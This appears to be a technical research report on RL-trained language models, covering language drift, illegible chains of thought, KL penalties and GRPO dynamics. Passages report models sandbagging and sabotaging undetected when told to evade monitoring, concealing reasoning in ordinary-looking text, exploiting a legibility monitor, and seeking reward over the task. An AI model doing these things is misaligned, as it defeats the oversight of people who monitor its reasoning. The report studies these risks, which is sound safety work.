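The Targon percentages come from Jose's stored data and differ somewhat from those in his paper, for reasons nostalgebraist could not find. This discrepancy is much smaller than the difference between hosts. R1's weights were supposed to be the same on both hosts, so most of the gibberish probably came from a fault in how Targon ran the model, not from its training. Both hosts appear to have stored the weights in a compressed 8-bit format, so compression alone doesn't explain the difference between them.

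Jose replied that he found this convincing and that his paper does not support some of its claims. He added that GPT-4o had sometimes given high scores to text that was legible but hard to follow. He thought his results for Qwen models might depend less on the host, though he wasn't confident.

The re-run also provides evidence on whether gibberish helps. On the questions where R1's reasoning at Targon averaged 7 or above, R1 answered 78 per cent wrong at Targon and 48 per cent wrong at Novita. Jose objected that illegible text could still help a model more than no text, even if legible text would help it more. In a separate test with 100 samples for each of 100 questions, he had found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness.

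The SPAR project points out another weakness of the deletion test. A chain of thought with pieces missing is unlike anything the model normally produces, so accuracy could fall even if the deleted pieces carried no information. As a better test, the project proposes training one copy of the base model on the original responses and another on the same responses without the gibberish, then comparing their accuracy.

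### Odd words and shorthand in OpenAI's models

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, described odd vocabulary in an OpenAI reasoning model. A list of unusual words doesn't show whether the model uses them with a consistent meaning, or whether replacing them would change its answers. METR's GPT-5 sample has the same limitation. It also shows only that such text occurs in the model's reasoning, not how often.

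Sullivan and Koller also cite Panfilov and colleagues (2026), who extracted hidden reasoning from commercial models and found text that people can't read. OpenAI doesn't publish its full training recipes, so outsiders can't connect any of these cases to the presence or absence of a KL penalty.

GPT-6 Astra's shorthand is easier to explain. In the version of the test that ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models, a model chooses which notes to carry from one turn to the next, and short, precise notes save space. ARC Prize has seen similar notation from other models but considered Astra's unusually precise and dense. The shorthand is good evidence that compressed text can help a model, but weaker evidence about how Astra reasons in private, because ARC Prize found it in the notes and couldn't see the hidden chain of thought.

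OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra states that the model's monitorability, or how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from its chain of thought, has decreased since GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's documentation calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

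A chain of thought can leave out incriminating information and still be readable. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and its overview doesn't mention odd words or gibberish. The decline in monitorability is therefore a separate finding from the loss of readability in R1-Zero.

### What a correctness reward permits

Sullivan and Koller define language drift as KL(human‖π), the divergence of the trained policy π from an ideal distribution of human reasoning and answers. They prove that when training rewards only correct answers, drift has no upper limit in any run where the average reward never falls. They also prove that supervised fine-tuning keeps drift below a fixed limit, because it always pulls the model toward the same example texts.

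To prove that drift has no limit, Sullivan and Koller construct a policy that moves gradually toward giving the correct answer after the least human-like reasoning available. Reward rises along the way while the wording gets arbitrarily strange. As they acknowledge, this shows that the reward permits such a run, not that training tends to produce one. If strange wording gets no more reward than ordinary wording, the gradient calculations earlier in this report imply that training favours whichever is already more common, which in a pretrained model is usually the readable wording.

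Another theorem in the paper states that limiting drift also limits reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't keep reasoning monitorable at the frontier without losing performance. But their measure of drift covers final answers as well as reasoning. Suppose people get a type of problem wrong 20 per cent of the time, and a model reproduces human reasoning exactly except that it writes wrong solutions less often. Its drift is 0.43 if it errs 1 per cent of the time and about 2.3 if it errs once in a million attempts. If it never errs, its drift is infinite even though it is perfectly readable.

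They reply that on problems people can't solve, a correct answer after typical human reasoning would mean the words had changed meaning. That may be true where human reasoning almost always fails, but it doesn't apply where people sometimes write a readable correct solution, because training can make that solution more common. They have not yet tested this theorem in experiments.

The usual KL penalty also takes the two distributions in the opposite order from Sullivan and Koller's measure, which makes it much more sensitive to occasional gibberish. Suppose a policy writes ordinary text 80 per cent of the time and gibberish otherwise, and the reference would produce that gibberish with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰. If the reference stands in for human text, Sullivan and Koller's measure gives about 0.2, while the KL penalty's divergence is about 19.5.

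### Readability when the task is new to the model

Sullivan and Koller tested whether reward-only training makes reasoning harder to follow than supervised training does. They trained three purely pretrained models, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on GSM8K, using either supervised training on human-written solutions or DAPO's version of GRPO. They ran each combination of model and training method with five random seeds.

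To measure legibility, they cut each chain of thought at ten points, from 0 to 90 per cent of its length. Three small instruction-tuned models then tried to guess the final answer from the partial reasoning without seeing the question. The reasoning counted as legible if their guess matched the trained model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. The last column of the table shows the gap in legibility between the two training methods, summarised across the cuts. A negative number means the reward-trained model was harder to follow.

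| Model | First-answer accuracy before training | Accuracy after reward training | Accuracy after supervised training | Legibility gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma | 2% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen | 41% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 |

Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs when the task is new to the model. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and much of its gain came from learning to stop after its answer instead of inventing another question. Llama and Gemma had to learn more, and their reasoning became harder to follow. The gaps were similar when Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints with matching accuracy.

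This fits the idea that text stays readable when it already leads to right answers, because reward then strengthens solutions the model was writing anyway. But three models are too few to separate the effect of the task's newness from the models' other differences. The readers were also very small models, and a mistaken argument is hard to predict even in plain English. In the paper's example of drift, the trained model confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it, which could equally be an ordinary mistake by a weak model.

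Sullivan and Koller also tested whether models trained with different seeds could follow one another's reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, the reward-trained runs were worse at this than the supervised runs, and Sullivan and Koller infer that each run drifted in its own direction. However, the supervised runs had an advantage because they had all imitated the same set of solutions.

### Nonsense that has no use

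Strange text can also persist without helping the model reach the answer. GRPO gives every token in a response equal credit, so a nonsense word in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. If responses with nonsense succeed as often as others, the reward makes nonsense neither more nor less common.

The SPAR project produced this kind of text by raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common during training. At a temperature of 1.5, a token with odds of 1 to 999 against a single alternative gets odds of 1 to 100. The project trained the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation on GSM8K at this temperature, with a small entropy bonus. Accuracy rose or stayed level while stray words became more frequent, and some, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", recurred across seeds. The steps needed for the answer remained legible among the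 stray words. Without the bonus, or at a temperature of 1.3, the runs showed little or no such text.

On a larger and harder set of problems, nonsense appeared at temperature 1.5 even without the bonus, and eventually persisted when the trained model sampled at temperature 1. The team could not explain why the bonus had seemed necessary before. A commenter on the project suggested that a model might eventually come to use nonsense words just because they are available, but the experiments were too short to test this.

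DAPO describes another way nonsense can survive training. Very long responses often contained gibberish and repeated words. If the loss is averaged within each response first, every response counts equally, so a token in a 10,000-token response has a twentieth of the weight of one in a 500-token response. Each token in a long, incoherent failure therefore receives only a small penalty. This was one of DAPO's reasons for averaging over all tokens instead.

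Attempts to control the length of reasoning had mixed effects. The SPAR project rewarded short answers to try to produce compressed but useful reasoning, but did not succeed. Under very tight limits, the model mostly guessed. Under looser limits, it shortened its reasoning to about 180 tokens and stayed generally legible, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80 per cent to 47 per cent. A commenter reported that the reasoning of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that made forecasts had been shrinking during training, and that a penalty that kept it near 1,000 tokens led to strange, padded prose. The commenter had deleted the training logs, so this report is only anecdotal.

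### Isolating the KL penalty

Few of the results above provide evidence about the effect of the KL penalty. R1 and R1-Zero used the same KL settings. Sullivan and Koller compared reward training with supervised training, the legibility of R1's responses depended on the host, and OpenAI has not published the training recipes for its models.

Jiao and colleagues varied only the penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an already fine-tuned model, on competition mathematics using GRPO, with and without a penalty toward the fixed starting model. They measured legibility by how unlikely the trained model's reasoning was under the starting model, as the average negative log probability per token. They also tested how well the trained model solved problems when the starting model wrote every other step.

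| Training | Solved alone in 4 attempts | Solved with the starting model | Surprise per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, best checkpoint (step 200) | 55.56% | 52.40% | 0.129 |
| GRPO, step 120 | 53.14% | 50.60% | 0.114 |
| GRPO with β = 0.001 | 55.24% | 52.09% | 0.131 |
| GRPO with β = 0.1 | 50.15% | 49.15% | 0.114 |
| Tandem training | 54.85% | 54.74% | 0.118 |

A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, the value R1-Zero used, made no measurable difference to the surprise score. Apart from the policy's entropy, that score is the quantity the penalty acts on, so a penalty that doesn't reduce it is unlikely to prevent subtler kinds of unreadable text.

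With β at 0.1, surprise fell, but accuracy also fell by more than five points. Ordinary GRPO stopped at step 120 had the same surprise score and was about three points more accurate, although each accuracy figure is uncertain by about two points. Stopping early did at least as well here as a strong penalty, as the earlier comparison between the two would suggest.

The score doesn't measure readability for people. The tokens that GRPO made more common were mostly headings, bold labels and horizontal rules, which a person can read without trouble. The starting model and the GRPO-trained model gave about 96 per cent of their next-token probability to the same tokens. Even without a penalty, the output in this run showed no sign of becoming gibberish, though the run lasted only 200 steps and began from a model that already wrote tidy prose.

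The SPAR project also tried KL penalty coefficients from −0.1 to 0.1. Negative values reward the model for moving away from its starting point. Models trained with them often solved the problem legibly and then added long strings of random or repeated tokens, which increases divergence without spoiling the answer. At a low sampling temperature of 0.3, models trained with a coefficient of −0.05 often stayed fully legible. For positive values, the project reports accuracy and how often the word "determine" appears in the reasoning, but not how readability changed, so its results don't show whether an ordinary penalty helps. The project used small distilled models and trained only a small set of added weights.

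### The costs of keeping reasoning readable

Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning reduces accuracy less than a strong KL penalty does. However, it needs good examples, which are hardest to get for problems that people struggle with. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it can also weaken unrelated skills. Its influence on style may fade over a long reinforcement learning run because nothing maintains it during that training.

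Developers can instead reward readability directly. As with the language rewards described earlier, a model may learn to satisfy the readability detector without its reasoning becoming easier to read. The SPAR project refers to an earlier attempt to train against a legibility monitor, which the models easily learned to exploit.

Even a reward that can't be exploited in this way may have a serious side effect. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may write a tidy explanation that no longer reflects how it reached its answer. Jiao and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Skaf and colleagues, which reports that language models can learn to conceal reasoning in ordinary-looking text when training supervises the chain of thought. For someone trying to detect misbehaviour, such text could be worse than obvious gibberish, because it gives no warning that something is missing.

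Rewarding only the final answer avoids this kind of direct pressure. In Sullivan and Koller's experiments, swapping Qwen's chain of thought for a different one lowered the probability of its original answer by about 0.84 to 0.92 after reward training and by about 0.85 to 0.87 after supervised training, so the answers depended on the written reasoning about equally in both cases. However, nothing in the reward preserves readability if training begins to erode it.

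The tandem training in the last row of the table is a less direct approach. Jiao and colleagues had the trained model and its frozen starting model take turns writing each response, switching at random between words, and rewarded it only if the final answer was right. The trained model therefore received more reward when the weaker starting model could continue its reasoning. It performed about as well alone as the GRPO model, and almost as well when the starting model wrote half the steps. Training to the best checkpoint took 9.4 hours, compared with 7.8 for GRPO. Jiao and colleagues caution that success doesn't prove the weaker model understood the reasoning, because the weaker model may have corrected errors or partly solved the problem itself.

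A KL penalty also rewards reasoning for how it reads, since it favours text that is likely under the reference model, though at β = 0.001 it is probably too weak to matter. A coefficient large enough to change the wording could create the same incentive to write ordinary-looking text regardless of the underlying computation. Jiao and colleagues measured how predictable the reasoning became at β = 0.1, but not whether it remained an accurate record of how the model reached its answers.

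## Whether the remaining influence of pretraining counts as a pull

A model trained without a KL penalty still keeps much of its base model's behavior, including most of its next-token predictions, its preferences among equally rewarded styles and the limits on which answers it samples. If this influence is a pull, the model should move back toward its base once reward no longer changes it; otherwise it should stay where it is.

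### Four kinds of influence

Pretraining can affect a reward-trained model in at least four ways:

- A restoring force changes the weights so that the model moves back when it departs from the base model. A KL penalty toward a fixed base model is an example.
- A sampling limit prevents training from rewarding answers that the model almost never writes.
- A tie-breaker decides between behaviours that earn the same reward.
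- A stored disposition is a habit in the weights that shows on prompts unlike the training tasks.

A model trained on mathematics might keep writing in full sentences for several reasons. If a restoring force is at work, the model would return to full sentences after drifting into shorthand. If the cause is a sampling limit, the model never tries shorthand, so shorthand never earns a reward. If pretraining only breaks ties, the model sometimes tries shorthand, but it earns no more reward than full sentences do. If the model has a stored disposition, it would also write full sentences in letters and stories, which the training never covered. Someone who reads only the model's mathematics can't tell these cases apart.

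*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) collects examples of stored dispositions in Anthropic's Claude models. It argues that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and that later training mostly selects and refines one of them, the assistant. When a tester started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock goal from stories about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that later training encouraged this. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a programming notebook and wrote the file's metadata.

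Later training also creates dispositions. In another test, a user's message offered two tasks, one harmless and one harmful, and said that a coin flip would decide between them. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message, it gave 88 per cent probability to the side of the coin that led to the harmless task and 1 per cent to the other. Its pretrained base model typically gave about even odds over 50 versions of the test. Training on the assistant's replies had changed how the model predicted the user's text. Anthropic doesn't publish its full training methods, so these examples can't show what a KL penalty would have changed.

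### A group in which every answer is correct

If GRPO samples 16 answers to a prompt and all 16 are right, every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the only gradient left comes from the KL term. Without that term, the prompt contributes no gradient, however far the policy has moved from the base model.

With a penalty toward a fixed, purely pretrained base model, the whole update points back to that model. The base model in the earlier example has probabilities of 0.20 for clean English, 0.01 for mixed languages and 0.79 for wrong answers. Suppose the trained policy is now almost always right and writes 75 per cent of its answers in clean English and the rest in mixed languages, and that 12 of the 16 samples are in clean English and 4 are mixed. With one logit per response and GRPO's usual KL estimate, the gradient raises the logit for clean English by 0.0425β and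 lowers the logit for mixing by the same amount. This moves the policy back toward the base model's 20-to-1 ratio of clean English to mixed languages.

This pull is weak. With β at 0.04, each logit changes by 0.0017, before multiplying by the learning rate. If one of the 16 answers had been wrong, the reward part of the update would have lowered that answer's logit by about 0.24, or 140 times as much. With β at 0.001, the ratio is about 5,700.

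On average over many groups, the penalty also makes wrong answers more likely again, because the base model assigns them 79 per cent of its probability. No wrong answer appeared in this group, so the sampled estimate misses that effect. If the reference is an instruction-tuned model, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the pull is toward instruction tuning as much as toward pretraining.

R1-Zero's training replaced the reference policy every 400 steps, so the KL penalty pulled the model toward a policy at most 400 steps old. If that policy mixed languages in 25 per cent of its answers and the current one mixes them in 20 per cent, the penalty pushes the rate back up, away from the base model.

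Groups in which every answer is correct are common, and *DAPO* reports that their number keeps rising during training. In *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025), every answer was wrong in nearly 45 per cent of groups of 16 early in training, and in about 35 per cent at the end. That recipe sets β to zero, so those groups contributed nothing to the update. With a KL term, each would have moved the model slightly toward the reference. DAPO discards both kinds of group, so adding a KL penalty to it would not have this effect.

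Even without a penalty, the weights may move a little. Other prompts in the same batch change them, and optimisers such as AdamW, which DAPO used, keep a running average of past gradients that continues to move the weights for some steps. AdamW's weight decay also shrinks the weights slightly, toward zero rather than the base model. At DAPO's learning rate and a common decay setting of 0.01, 10,000 steps would shrink each weight by about 0.01 per cent.

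### The argument that only reward pulls

The all-correct group supports a short argument about training without a KL penalty:

1. A pull toward the base model requires a term in the update that opposes departure from that model.
2. Training without a KL penalty has no such term.
3. What remains in the update is the reward.
4. Therefore, only reward pulls.

The second premise holds for recipes like DAPO. Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current batch, not from the base model. A reward for keeping to one language may favour something the base model already does, but it would favour the same behaviour if the base model mixed languages. The argument doesn't apply to R1-Zero, which was trained with a KL term.

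The first premise is easier to attack, because it is false if a pull is anything that keeps behaviour near the base model. Sampling limits, tie-breakers and stored dispositions all keep a model near what pretraining made likely, though none of them is a term in the update. Early stopping strengthens the objection because, under the natural policy gradient, it gives the same policy as a KL penalty, so one can't tell from the final model whether the objective included a penalty.

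A defender can reply that these influences belong to the model's history, whereas a pull has to act now. Suppose two runs start from different base models and happen to arrive at the same weights. Without a KL penalty, the same prompts and samples give both runs the same next update (ignoring the optimiser's running averages). A penalty toward each run's own base model would make the updates differ, because the penalty depends directly on that model. Without one, the base model can affect training only through the current weights. By this test, early stopping is not a pull either, because the run would keep moving away from the base model if someone resumed it.

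This reply works for training but is less useful for explaining behaviour. The weights that carry the effects of pretraining also produce every response, so a habit from pretraining can be as active in a finished model as anything it learned from reward. Reward also becomes history once training ends, because no checker scores the model's answers and reward's influence remains only in the weights. Calling pretraining history and reward a pull therefore makes sense only during training.

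Some research claims that a restoring force pulls models back toward their pretraining distribution even without a penalty. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that language models are "elastic", meaning that they tend to keep the distribution they learned in pretraining. It also reports that the more deeply developers have aligned a model, the faster it returns to that distribution when fine-tuned in the opposite direction, and it explains this with a theory of data compression. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the effect as a restoring force that comes from the much greater volume of pretraining data. It reports that training a model away from its alignment consistently gives a lower loss than training it toward alignment, and that larger models rebound more strongly.

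In these experiments, however, the researchers supply the data that pushes the model back. The all-correct group has no such data, so elasticity is no reason to expect a return there. The results are better evidence that a model relearns old behaviour easily, which is closer to a stored disposition than to a pull. They also concern alignment training, not reinforcement learning on mathematics. If the same asymmetry holds in that setting, updates that are neutral about style could move the model toward pretrained habits more readily than away from them. That would be a weak pull of a kind the first premise does not cover.

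### Whether reward becomes the model's goal

The claim that only reward pulls on the model can also suggest that the trained model is trying to get reward. Turner (2022) argues against this inference in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward. He expects that agents trained with policy gradient methods such as PPO will generally not become like this.

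His reason is that reward acts on the computations that produced the rewarded action. Suppose someone presses a button to reward an agent for putting rubbish in a bin. The agent was presumably processing the rubbish and the bin at the time, so the update strengthens the steps that recognise rubbish and pick it up. If nothing in the agent was directed at the button, the update doesn't strengthen any tendency to seek it.

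The main objection Turner considers is that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward. He replies that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If the agent earns reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

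In reinforcement learning with a checker, the checker gives each response a single number as its reward, which contains very little information about goals. Suppose the task is to sum the primes below 20. A response earns 1 whether it adds them correctly, recalls 77 from pretraining or guesses 77, and GRPO makes all three kinds of response more likely. The checker assigns the reward after the response is complete, so the model can earn it without representing it.

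Turner remarks in a footnote that the effect of an update depends on the existing weights, and that training probably extends existing concepts more easily than it creates new ones. For example, an agent that already runs from wolves can learn to run from bears. On this view, pretraining plays an important part because it supplies the computations that reward selectively strengthens. In the Bayesian terms of Korbak and colleagues, evidence from reward keeps accumulating when there is no KL penalty, so the pretrained prior matters less and less wherever outputs differ in reward.

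*Two notions of a goal*, a LessWrong essay, agrees that agents typically don't learn to pursue reward as such, but rejects the idea that reward merely shapes them. It distinguishes the states an agent pursues from the quantity that measures its success, and counts reward as the second. One reason it gives is that an agent that keeps learning needs a common measure to weigh what it already knows how to get against the value of trying something new. This reason applies only weakly to current reasoning models, because during GRPO they vary their answers through random sampling, not by comparing expected rewards, and developers usually freeze the weights before release.

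A stronger criticism is that training should favour a policy that chooses whatever will score well over one that simply does the task, because the first should score higher whenever doing the task is not the best way to score well. How often that happens depends on the checker. It is rare in mathematics with a single numerical answer, but more common in programming, where a weak set of tests may pass bad code.

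Turner also acknowledges that he had not analysed what happens when a pretrained language model enters reinforcement learning. Such a model has already read about rewards, graders and people who cheat on tests. If it sometimes reasons about how a grader will mark its answer, and those responses score better, GRPO will strengthen that reasoning. The habit of seeking reward would then have come from pretraining. So knowing that only reward drives the weight updates isn't enough to tell what the resulting model aims at.

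### Conflict and slow learning

Two tendencies conflict in training if the update pushes the same behaviour in opposite directions, so that the policy can settle where the pushes cancel. A pretrained habit that merely changes slowly can look as though it is resisting the reward, but only one push acts on it, so no balance point stops the policy short of the highest reward.

Suppose a strategy always succeeds but the base model uses it in only 0.1 per cent of its responses, while its usual methods succeed half the time. With a KL penalty and β at 0.1, the optimal policy uses the strategy about 13 per cent of the time, however long the run lasts. With β at 0.04, it uses the strategy 99.6 per cent of the time. Without a penalty, the expected update always raises the strategy's probability, but progress is very slow at first because the strategy appears in only about one in every 63 groups of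 16 responses.

When GRPO samples an unlikely strategy and it succeeds, the update doesn't suppress the strategy, because a rare success gets a large advantage. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) warns that a lucky guess gets the same large advantage. An unlikely strategy stays rare because it is seldom sampled and because clipping slows its rise, though clipping doesn't favour the base model's alternative.

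*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that R1-Zero's use of words associated with reflection, such as "mistake" and "verify", rose to five to seven times its level at the start of training. The word "wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. Steady growth can produce the same pattern, so the slow start does not by itself show that an old habit resisted training and then gave way. If the odds of a strategy double every 500 steps, one that starts at 0.1 per cent reaches only 3 per cent after 2,500 steps, then 51 per cent after 5,000.

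If the reward ignores a habit such as reasoning in readable prose, there is no conflict, because nothing pushes on the habit. If shorthand earns slightly more than prose, reward pushes against prose and nothing pushes back, though prose may survive for a long time because shorthand is rare at first and the gradient changes rare behaviour slowly. Marks and colleagues mention Gemini models that express extreme distress over difficult coding tasks, and note that some of these emotional responses seem to hurt performance. If expressing distress does lower reward, the habit could have survived because such situations were rare in training or because training had not yet removed it, so its survival isn't evidence that something pushes back against the reward.

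A trained model's tendencies can still conflict while it writes. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model had a strong tendency to say no to simple arithmetic questions like this one, as well as a tendency to be knowledgeable and helpful. Habits from pretraining could compete with habits from reward in the same way. Someone who sees only the output might reasonably call this a pull, although no term in the training objective opposes the reward.

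### Tests that would separate the accounts

Researchers could take a trained policy and continue the run with the same reward for every answer. With a penalty toward a fixed base model, the optimum is then the base model, so the policy should slowly return to it and lose accuracy on the way. With a moving reference, the policy should drift back by at most one interval's worth of change and then stay there. With no penalty, it should stay where it is, apart from small optimiser effects. This last result follows from the algebra, so the no-penalty run would mainly check the training code. It would be more useful to measure how fast the policy returns at each penalty strength β. Researchers would need to switch off any filter that discards groups with identical rewards. They should also use GRPO rather than a method that multiplies the update by the raw reward, which would reinforce every sampled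 answer and let the policy drift at random.

A second test would vary both β and the starting point. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of one purely pretrained model, so that one usually writes its solutions in clean English and the other usually mixes languages. They would then train both with a reward that ignores language, at several values of β and with several seeds, measuring the penalty from the original model. The accounts make different predictions:

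| Observation | Penalty toward the original model | Penalty toward a moving reference | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reward for every answer | Policy returns to the original model | Policy moves back slightly, then stays | Policy stays |
| Two copies with opposite styles | Styles converge | Styles stay mostly apart | Styles stay apart |
| Several seeds from one copy | Similar final styles | Styles spread by chance | Styles spread by chance |

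At β = 0.001, the two copies might converge too slowly for researchers to see it during the run, so the direction in which their styles change would be more informative than the styles they end with. The predictions also depend on both styles succeeding equally often, which researchers would have to check.

Prompts far from the training tasks would test for stored dispositions. Researchers could take penalised and unpenalised models with the same accuracy in mathematics and give them requests for letters and stories, as well as plain text without chat formatting. The usual penalty applies only to responses to training prompts, so it can affect responses to distant prompts only through shared weights. If both models keep the base model's habits equally well, a restoring force isn't needed to explain their survival. Shenfeld and colleagues found little forgetting after GRPO without a penalty,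 which suggests that no such force is needed, though their language models were small. Comparing next-token probabilities, as in the coin-flip test, would detect changes too small to show in the generated text.

To test for elasticity, researchers could take a model whose style has drifted from its base model's during training without a KL penalty. They would briefly fine-tune one copy on text in the old style and another on text in an unfamiliar style to which the drifted model assigns equally low probability. If the first copy learns much faster, the weights still hold a trace of the base model that doesn't show in the drifted model's behaviour. That trace would make it easier for the model to return to the old style, but it would still need training data that moved it in that direction.
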